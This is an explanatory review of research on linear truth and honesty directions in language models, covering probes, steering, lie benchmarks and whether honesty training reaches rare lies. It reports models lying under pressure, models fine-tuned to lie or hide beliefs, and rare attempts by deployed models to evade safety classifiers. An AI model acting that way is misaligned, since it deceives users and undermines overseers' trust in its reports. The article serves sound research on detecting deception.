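# Linear truth and honesty directions in language models, and whether training against common lies reaches rare ones

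## Lies, activations and why training can miss a lie

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, sometimes make false statements. Often the model has the fact wrong. At other times it answers a neutral question correctly, then contradicts that answer when an instruction or a goal leads it to. Researchers call the contradicting statement a lie. A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, while it reads or writes a sentence. Since the early 2020s, researchers have found that they can often use one linear measurement of these numbers to distinguish true statements from false ones, or honest answers from deceptive ones.

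That finding matters because developers make models more honest partly by correcting lies found in samples of their output, and a model in public use gives far more answers than any sample holds. Correcting the frequent lies might also suppress lies that no sample contained if many kinds of lie depend on a common internal signal, but there is much less reason to expect this if each kind has its own mechanism.

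### Inside a language model

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer computes a result for each token from that token's list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the token's list. This running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers inside one layer at one token. Many of the experiments use Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers per token. Llama is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights, the billions of numbers that are learned in training and determine what each layer computes.

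After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and even a very improbable answer will appear if enough people send the prompt.

An activation with 8,192 numbers is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. The score of an activation **h** along a direction **v** is their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries:

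v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d

With three dimensions and v = (0.5, 0, 0.5), the activation (2, −1, 3) scores 2.5 and the activation (−1, 4, 0) scores −0.5. The middle number has no effect because v is zero there. A truth direction is one along which activations for true statements score high and those for false statements score low. An honesty direction separates activations produced when a model is answering honestly from those produced when it intends to deceive. The two directions can differ, because an assistant that quotes a false claim to correct it is processing a falsehood while being honest.

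A linear probe turns such a score into a classifier. Researchers fit a direction and a cut-off to activations labelled "lie" and "honest", then test the probe on new cases. They usually report the probe's performance as AUROC, the chance that it scores a random lie above a random honest answer. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC doesn't show where to put the cut-off, so a probe with a good AUROC can still work poorly as a lie detector.

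Training changes the weights. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In each case, developers define a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad by their standard. The gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and how steeply the loss rises. The computer changes the weights slightly in the opposite direction, then repeats with new examples.

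Some of those examples are off-policy, meaning that people or another model wrote the text. In on-policy training, the model writes the responses, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Either way, a lie that appears in none of the examples contributes nothing to the gradient. Its probability can still change as a side effect of training on other responses, because the same weights produce all of the model's answers.

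### Lies and errors

For years, many tests of "truthfulness" rewarded models for knowing more, since a model that knows more makes fewer false statements. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates knowledge from honesty by comparing the statement S that a model makes under pressure, the belief B that it reports when asked neutrally, and the truth T. The model is inaccurate when B differs from T, and it lies when S differs from B. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that consistently puts the rate below 5%, even under pressure, is wrong but honest. A model that answers 11.4% to a neutral question and then writes "below 5%" in a press statement has lied.

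The benchmark has 1,500 scenarios, 1,000 of them public. For each, the researchers gave the model a prompt with a reason to lie, and separately asked it the same neutral question three times to find out what it believed. For yes-or-no propositions, they added two indirect questions as a check. If the neutral answers were inconsistent, they recorded no belief and therefore no lie. They did not count evasive answers as lies either. Another language model scored the answers, and on 150 examples its verdicts matched hand labels 86.4% of the time.

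Ten well-known models from early 2025 lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of scenarios. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used for training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (a correlation of −0.60).

Some newer models do far better. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for Code World Model, a coding model from Meta. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores from the two documents are only loosely comparable, because a score that counts honest answers treats evasion differently from one that counts the absence of lies. But a model that seldom lies in scenarios built to provoke lying probably lies much less in ordinary use, so developers have fewer examples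 to correct.

Defining a lie by belief alone is broader than everyday usage, which also requires an intent to deceive. Ren and colleagues wrote that intent into their scenarios but did not test for it. Much of the work on lie detectors drops the requirement and counts as a lie any statement that the model makes while internally representing it as false.

### The trouble with belief

That definition depends on knowing what the model believes, which a neutral question does not always reveal. Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to remove the pressure, and the model's own account of whether it had lied agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases. This supports the method overall, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that individual labels are much less reliable than the overall rate.

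Role-play is one reason. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified material under the White House, and the president asks whether the documents are secure after an incident. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, adding stage directions about its upright posture and steady voice. This counts as a lie under the benchmark's rule, but it also looks like fiction, and an actor isn't deceiving anyone by saying false things in a role. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use. The larger, newer models rated most MASK settings much less plausible than prompts from actual products. The researchers point out that asking this question can itself make a model suspicious, so the ratings do not prove that the model had doubts while it was answering the original prompt.

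Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the plain instruction changed the model's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" is a mistake rather than a lie, even though the same model says otherwise in an empty conversation.

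Researchers often study lying by fine-tuning a model to lie, and they call the result a model organism. This training makes it harder to tell whether a false statement is a lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may instead have come to believe the new claim, or have learned a reflex that connects the question to the answer, with nothing inside the model that marks the answer as false. The output would be the same in all three cases. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. This casts doubt on both the good and the bad results of lie detectors tested on these models.

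Their remedy was to train 13 model organisms that state the hidden belief in their chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. When one of them is asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine endings, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. On unfamiliar tasks where gender mattered only implicitly, the versions built on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B in 78%. This is better evidence than earlier organisms provided, but it has a built-in bias. Showing that a model secretly believes the opposite of what it states already requires detecting the lie, so the verified examples include only lies that some method can catch.

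Belief also comes in degrees. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents that treated a false claim as fact, then tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represents things it knows. Plausible falsehoods often passed all three tests. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law to physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The definition doesn't clearly settle whether the model was lying when it solved the problems.

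Measuring behaviour better does not remove the difficulty, because training shapes behaviour. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to treat any claim placed in a special tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions about claims the model had not seen before, training on ten thousand facts raised the share of answers that acted on the claim without citing the tag from 0.09 to 0.86. They then rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag. They warn that this makes the measure harder to trust, so they also checked the activations for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong", and found few. Studies of lying now tend to combine consistent neutral answers, actions that depend on the belief, and readings from inside the model.

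### The arithmetic of rare lies

Suppose a model tells a certain lie with probability p in each response, independently of the others. The chance that n sampled responses contain no instance of it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). The expected number of instances is np. For a lie told once in a million responses:

| Responses | Expected lies | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
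| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| 3 million | 3 | 5% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically zero |

A developer who samples 100,000 responses in training will most likely never see the lie, while users who receive a billion answers should see it about a thousand times. Even if the developer's sample includes the lie, training on it has little effect, because one bad response among 100,000 contributes a very small share of the total weight change.

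Some prompts are more likely than others to provoke a given behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each prompt its own probability pᵢ, so the chance of at least one occurrence across n prompts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They observe that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models receive billions of queries a day. Their method uses the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a large one. With 900 prompts, they predicted the risk at 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse forecasts. The method needs a named behaviour to measure, so it is of little use for a lie that nobody has thought of.

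Collecting rare behaviour by brute force is possible but takes a huge number of samples. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew a billion short responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, with 50 million for each of 20 prompts. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 responses, 50 million responses yield about 500 examples. They also tried methods that need less computation, such as instructing the model to show the behaviour and adding a vector to its activations. No method was both efficient and faithful to the examples that arise naturally. A simple text search could spot the behaviours they studied, such as a swear word or a Chinese character. Lies have no such marker, so each candidate would need a check of what the model believes.

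Deployed systems already misbehave at low rates. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A rate just under that limit would mean nearly a hundred cases per million completions.

### Rare answers and rare situations

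The overall rate of a lie combines how often each prompt x occurs with how likely the lie is in reply to it:

overall rate = Σ P(x) · P(lie | x)

The same one-in-a-million rate of lying can arise in two ways. The lie may be an improbable answer to a common prompt. For example, a coding assistant might say its tests passed when they failed, once in every million ordinary requests for a status report. Or the lie may be the likely answer to a rare prompt. Another assistant might deny a data breach nearly every time a regulator asks about one, but only one conversation in a million involves that question from a regulator.

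Sampling more answers to the same training prompts will eventually expose a rare answer, but it can't expose a rare situation that the prompts leave out. Someone has to think of that situation, such as one involving a regulator, and add it to the prompts. Jones and colleagues make a similar distinction between failures that testers miss because deployment involves more prompts than the test and failures they miss because users send different prompts. The two distinctions don't match exactly, since a rare situation can be part of the ordinary stream of prompts and still be missing from a small sample.

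Honesty training may reach rare answers more easily than rare situations. A rare answer starts from a prompt on which the model has practised honest replies, so the corrections have at least acted on similar activations, whereas a rare situation may produce activations unlike any that training corrected. An extreme case is a model that researchers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers only when the user's name is Alice. If no user named Alice appears in later honesty training, every sampled answer may be honest while the model would still give Alice wrong answers.

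### The argument as a chain

The hope that training on common lies will also remove rare ones, by way of a shared direction, depends on five claims:

1. Different kinds of lie share a direction in activation space.
2. The model uses that direction when it lies.
3. Training on common lies changes this shared part of the computation.
4. The change carries over to rare lies.
5. The effect lasts through further training and into use.

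Each link can fail while the others hold. Smith and colleagues expect simple, reflex-like deception to use separate mechanisms, in which case there may be no common direction to find. Even where a direction exists, a probe may detect activations that represent a statement as false but don't affect what the model writes. Researchers have to intervene to test for an effect. For instance, they can steer the model by adding the direction to its activations while it runs, then check whether its answers change.

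Training may also bypass a direction that the model does use. It can lower the loss by teaching a narrow habit, such as adding a disclaimer when answering questions like those in the sample, without changing the shared computation. Or it can change that computation enough to stop weakly motivated lies, but not a lie that other parts of the network strongly promote in an unfamiliar situation. Later fine-tuning can undo the change, and the model's representation of truth can also shift, so that a probe fitted before training no longer measures the same thing afterwards.

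Even if a link in this argument fails, training against common lies could still remove rare ones. A model might learn a general habit of honest reporting that no single direction captures, and that habit might extend to cases absent from training. The most important experiments therefore train a model against some lies and test directly for others, whatever the probes show.

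## How a truth direction is found and tested

To find a truth direction, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run each one through a model and look for a vector that separates the activations for true statements from those for false ones. Such vectors are easy to find, but showing that one measures truth is harder because true and false statements usually differ in other ways too. Researchers need a different kind of experiment to show that the model uses the vector.

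### From labelled statements to a direction

The statements are simple because they must cover facts the model learned in training. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) filled in the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" twice for each large city, once correctly and once with a wrong country. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true sentences. Otherwise most sentences ending in "China" might have been true, and a probe could have scored well by detecting the word.

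The next step is to choose a token and a layer. A ten-token statement produces 800 activations in an 80-layer model, and those from the early tokens are of little use because the model has not yet reached the claim. Marks and Tegmark narrowed the choice by patching, or copying an activation from one run of a model into another. They ran Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model with 13 billion weights, on a prompt that ended "The city of Toronto is in Canada. This statement is:" and stored the activations. Then they replaced Toronto with Chicago, swapped in one stored activation at a time and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Three groups of activations had a large effect: those over the city's name, those over the last word of the statement and its full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the second group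 stored whether the statement was true, and they took their activations from the last layer in that group, layer 15, at the full stop.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler way to choose a layer in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They divided the variance between the true and false groups by the variance within them, and picked the layer with the highest ratio. For Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 12. In the older Llama 2 7B, the ratio had a clear peak for only one topic, Spanish vocabulary.

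Each statement now has one activation **h** and a label. The simplest direction is the difference of means, the average activation of the true statements minus the average for the false ones:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The usual cut-off lies halfway between the scores of the two averages.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability that the statement is true:

p = σ(v · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

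A computer then adjusts v and the constant b to minimise the average of this loss, in which y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The difference of means includes every feature whose average differs between the groups, even if it is unrelated to truth. Logistic regression gives weight to whatever helps separate the groups, which can include a feature unrelated to truth if it helps cancel noise. Marks and Tegmark prove that if both groups have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), which is the difference of means corrected for how the data spread.

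The last step is to test the probe on statements not used to fit it. A good score could still come from the probe rather than the model, since a flexible classifier can find patterns in almost anything. To check for this, Bao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights. Probes on its activations then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes another check, called *control tasks*, in which researchers give words random labels and see whether the probe can learn them. If it can, its score on the real labels may reflect memorised words.

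### Two worked examples

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is specific to geography and is 2 when the city and country in the sentence belong together and −2 when they don't.

| Statement | Activation | Score, fitted on the first two rows | Score, fitted on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
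| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The difference of means for the first two rows is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). With a cut-off of zero, a probe using this direction classifies those two statements correctly but gets both negated ones wrong. It relies mostly on whether the statement pairs Paris with the right country, which matches truth only when the statement doesn't contain "not". Logistic regression fitted on the same two rows finds a parallel direction, so it makes the same mistake. Fitting on all four rows changes the means to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which gives a direction of (2, 0) and classifies every statement correctly.

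The two methods can also disagree, and the direction that detects falsehood better can be worse for turning a false statement's activation into a true one's. Suppose truth adds (2, 0) to an activation, falsehood adds (−2, 0), and some unrelated feature, such as the style of the sentence, adds either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The true statements are then at (3, 1) and (1, −1), and the false ones at (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). The difference of means is (4, 0), which is the change that turns each false statement into the true one of the same style. Logistic regression instead tends towards (1, −1). This direction separates true from false more cleanly because it cancels the style, so both true statements score 2 and both false ones −2. But raising a false statement's score from −2 to 2 along this direction means adding (2, −2), which moves (−3, −1) to (−1, −3), a point that corresponds to no true statement.

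### The first truth probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction without any labels. They answered each question both "Yes" and "No", recorded an activation for each version, and subtracted the average of all the "Yes" activations and of all the "No" activations to remove the effect of the words themselves. Their method, contrast-consistent search, then fits a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. It minimises the sum of two terms:

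[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes one of them towards zero. Across five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not. This was early evidence that a probe on a model's activations can stay accurate when the model's output does not. However, any feature that takes opposite values in the two versions also satisfies the formula. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent feature left after removing "Yes" and "No" need not be knowledge.

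Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, on labelled sentences. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. With shuffled labels, accuracy on the training data fell from 86.4% to 62.5%, so the classifier was not just memorising. But Marks and Tegmark report that Levinstein and Herrmann later found it failed on sentences containing "not", as in the first worked example.

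Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, changed the activations. They fitted a probe to each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, in the original 7-billion-weight Llama model. The probe on the best head distinguished true from false answers with 83.3% accuracy. As the model wrote, they shifted the outputs of the best heads towards truth by a multiple of the standard deviation along each head's direction. With Alpaca, a version of Llama fine-tuned to follow instructions, this raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score came from TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions, so the gain does not show that the model became more honest when it had a reason to lie.

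### The Geometry of Truth

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether one direction could serve for different subjects and sentence forms. They used these datasets:

| Content | Statements |
|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 1,496, and the same number negated with "not" |
| Meanings of Spanish words | 354, and the same number negated |
| "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" | 1,980 of each |
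| Pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or" | 1,500 of each |
| Claims about companies | 1,200 |
| Miscellaneous claims | 4,450 |
| Factual recall | 31,960 |
| Ordinary text with a likely or unlikely last token | 10,000 |

The last set tests whether the direction instead measures how probable a text is. True statements about cities are usually probable, but true negated statements are usually improbable. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gave "France" the highest probability of any country. For negated Spanish statements, truth and log probability had a correlation of −0.89. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind, so the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

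Probes trained on facts transferred much further. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, a probe trained only on comparisons between numbers classified the Spanish statements with over 95% accuracy with every fitting method tested. Number comparisons and statements about Spanish vocabulary share almost no wording, so the probe is unlikely to have depended on particular words. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, as it does in the first worked example.

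Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. They showed the model two labelled Spanish examples and a third statement to judge, and shifted the activations at the end of that statement by the distance between the average false and average true statement. Let D be the probability of answering TRUE minus the probability of answering FALSE. For false statements, the effect of the shift is:

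(D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Zero means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model judged false statements as it normally judges true ones. If D is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, a shift that brings false statements to 0.3 has an effect of 0.75. A matching formula covers shifts from true to false. These are some of the results, with every direction tested on Spanish words:

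| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
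| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction found from sentences about cities could make the model treat the false statement "'fruta' means 'goat'" as true. The two fitting methods were about equally accurate as classifiers, but in the 13B model the difference-of-means direction had far more effect on the output.

Model size also mattered. In Llama 2 7B, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons. In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction for both. Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models represent truth more abstractly. Their statements were uncontroversial, however, so the direction could equally represent what people commonly believe.

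### Two dimensions for negated statements

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the awkward results with "not" come from two features, one that follows truth everywhere and one that reverses under negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler built a probe on an account of this type in *Truth is Universal* (2024). Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, describe it as a truth subspace that takes account of polarity, which means whether a statement is affirmative or negated. In two dimensions, the idea comes to this:

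h ≈ m + t·g + t·p·q

Here m is the average activation, t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is the general truth direction, and q is the direction that reverses when statements are negated. The first worked example has this form, with g = (1, 0) and q = (0, 2).

The formula explains why a probe can fail on negated statements even when the model still represents their truth. The difference of means is 2(g + q) for affirmative statements alone and 2(g − q) for negated ones. If g and q are perpendicular, the dot product of these two directions is 4(|g|² − |q|²). The directions are broadly opposite when q is longer, perpendicular when the lengths are equal, and increasingly aligned as g grows. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence across the layers of Llama 2 13B, where the directions for statements about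 cities and for their negations began opposed, became perpendicular and finally lined up.

Bao and colleagues found a similar change across models. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, using six topics from Bürger and colleagues' data. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Doing better than chance is a weak test, but the trend suggests that stronger models rely less on the feature that reverses under negation. Researchers still disagree about how far a single direction generalizes beyond negation.

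### From truth to honesty

To find an honesty direction, researchers vary the instruction and keep the statement the same. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection and placed each one after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be dishonest. For statement i, they recorded activations while the model processed the statement and subtracted:

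dᵢ = h(honest instruction, statement i) − h(dishonest instruction, statement i)

Averaging these differences would give a direction, but Zou and colleagues instead reversed the sign of every second difference and used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points spreads most. The reversal is necessary because this analysis removes whatever all the points have in common. For instance, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) vary only in their second number, but reversing the second difference gives (2, 1) and (−2, 1), which vary only in their first.

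The resulting vector distinguished the two instructions on held-out examples with over 90% accuracy. It also responded when Vicuna 33B, an open chat model, lied because of an incentive rather than an instruction. Adding the vector to a model's activations made it answer honestly after a prompt to lie, and subtracting it made an honest model claim that the world's highest mountain is in the United States. However, the detector was partly responding to the subject of dishonesty. In a story about a student tempted to misreport a grade, it flagged the phrase "say that I did better" in a sentence that argued against lying.

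This vector should differ from a truth direction because both halves of each pair contain the same true statement. Subtracting one half from the other removes anything that depends on the statement alone, including its truth, and leaves the model's response to the instruction. A truth probe is instead trained on statements that vary in truth, with no instruction to deceive. The two should also give different results when a model makes an honest mistake or misleads by choosing which true things to mention.

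von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared both kinds of probe on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the truth probe on facts about cities and Spanish words in a chat format, and built the honesty probe by Zou and colleagues' method. The tests set truth against something that often accompanies it:

| Test | Truth probe AUROC | Honesty probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
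| Earlier examples make the wrong answer more likely | 1.000 | 0.588 |
| The model plays a character who privately holds a false belief | 0.791 | 1.000 |
| The wrong answer obeys a formatting instruction and the right one breaks it | 0.105 | 0.069 |

The probes do not measure the same thing, although some of the gap may come from their different tokens and fitting methods. On the formatting test, both are almost perfectly backwards, which suggests that each had partly learned to detect whether the model obeyed instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues used a remedy similar to the one for negation. They added questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, and labelled the replies by their truth. The new truth probe scored 1.000 on all three tests, which they had designed it to pass. It also scored at least 0.900 on false claims by role-played characters, such as flat-earthers,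 in three models, including Gemma 4 31B (2026).

### Reading, transfer and control

These experiments test three different properties of a direction:

1. **Reading:** a probe separates true from false on new statements of the kind it was trained on.
2. **Transfer:** the same probe works, without refitting, on statements of another kind.
3. **Control:** changing activations along the direction changes what the model does.

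*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, formally defines the same three properties under the names weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability.

A probe can score perfectly even when it is unclear what the probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which a model is supposed to tell an ally a secret value, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be measuring either. After reward training, Gemma 2 9B lied to the rival every time. On the rival conversations, a probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value, which is what a probe for the expected answer would score. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The true value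 was therefore still readable, but the prompt had stated it, so the probe may have found a stored copy rather than a belief.

Changing a model's activations along a direction can fail to change its answers, even when a probe along that direction detects truth accurately and works on new subjects. For example, a model might store the truth of a statement twice, as the numbers a and b, while its later layers use only a. A probe that measures b would always be right, on every subject, but changing b would not affect the answer. Real activations have thousands of numbers and many partial copies of the same information, so a probe can easily put much of its weight on parts that later layers don't use.

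Experiments on real models support this. When Li and colleagues steered the original Llama 7B, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 30.5% to 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's direction and 42.3% with the difference of means. Zou and colleagues compared methods on another concept, how desirable a situation is. Logistic regression gave the most accurate probe, but strengthening or suppressing its direction hardly changed the model's behaviour. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a partial solution. Restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later layers made steering much more effective and lowered median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

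A direction that can steer a model may still be poor at classifying truth. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the direction derived from likely and unlikely text was a poor truth classifier, yet it moved the model's judgement of false statements most of the way towards true. Steering a model with a strong push along a direction also doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction. Removing the direction is a better test, because performance should drop if the model needs it. Zou and colleagues found that one method produced a direction that could steer the model but could be removed with no noticeable loss of accuracy.

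Tiwari and colleagues applied a removal test to Bürger and colleagues' probe, using Gemma 2 9B with instructions to answer factual questions incorrectly. With a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation into a sum of simpler features, they listed the 100 features that contributed most to the probe's direction and the 100 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. The two lists shared only 12 features. Removing shared features changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features from the probe's list alone changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When the researchers chose features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%.

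Part of this truth direction affects the model's answers, but removing that part did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True", and accuracy did not rise above its original 40%. The shared features controlled which word the model chose, whether or not that word was correct.

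## Why language models form a shared truth direction

A base model learns only to predict text that nobody has labelled true or false, so a truth direction may form because it helps with prediction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. "The Earth is flat" is more likely to appear on a page that calls the moon landing a hoax, so a model that detects that the first claim is false can better predict the rest of the page. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. To test it, they built a very small transformer in which this clustering produces a truth direction, then looked for similar behaviour in larger models.

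### Do false statements cluster?

Ravfogel and colleagues' evidence about real text comes from the 71,274 event mentions labeled "certain" in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of documents in which annotators marked whether each mentioned event happened. Of these mentions, 2.09% were certain-false. If the certain-false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from one document would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high, so finding one certain-false mention raises the chance that another mention in the same document is certain-false from about 2% to about 4%.

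However, these labels record whether the text says an event happened, not whether the text is true. Annotators judged each event from the text alone (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024, *MAVEN-FACT*). The attack in "The army did not attack" is labelled certain-false even if the sentence is true, and an event in a hoax told as fact is labelled certain-true. The documents are Wikipedia articles (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *MAVEN*), although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. The figures therefore show that events described as not happening cluster together, as they would in an article about a cancelled tour. It is still plausible that unreliable sources make several false claims at once, but this corpus doesn't measure that.

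### What one hidden bit is worth

The toy data consist of four-token sequences: a subject x, its attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′. Each subject has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, the truth rate, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the generator picks both at random:

- France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo
- France, Lima, Japan, Oslo

Let T be 1 for the first kind of sequence and 0 for the second. The model never sees T, but once it has memorised the facts it can infer T from the first pair. This helps it predict the last token. The loss on a token, measured in bits, is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With a large number A of possible attributes, the losses are approximately:

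| Sequence | Loss without T | Loss with T | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | log₂(1/ρ) | 0 | log₂(1/ρ) |
| Random | log₂ A + log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) | log₂ A | log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) |

Weighting each saving by how often it occurs gives the binary entropy of the truth rate:

H(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

At ρ = 0.5, inferring T saves one bit per sequence. At ρ = 0.9, it saves 0.152 bits on each true sequence and 3.32 on each random one, so the average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits. At ρ = 0.99, the average falls to 0.08 bits. A model trained on mostly true text therefore gains little from tracking truth, and it gains nothing if all the text is true.

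### How a comparison becomes a direction

The simplest version of the model has one attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far, and a normalization step, which divides an activation by its length. Each token has an input entry in the activation, which records its presence, and an output entry, which raises its score as the next token. A learned matrix W determines what each token contributes. Ravfogel and colleagues found that training gave W this structure, in which e marks an input entry, u marks an output entry, and the α and β terms are positive strengths:

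W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

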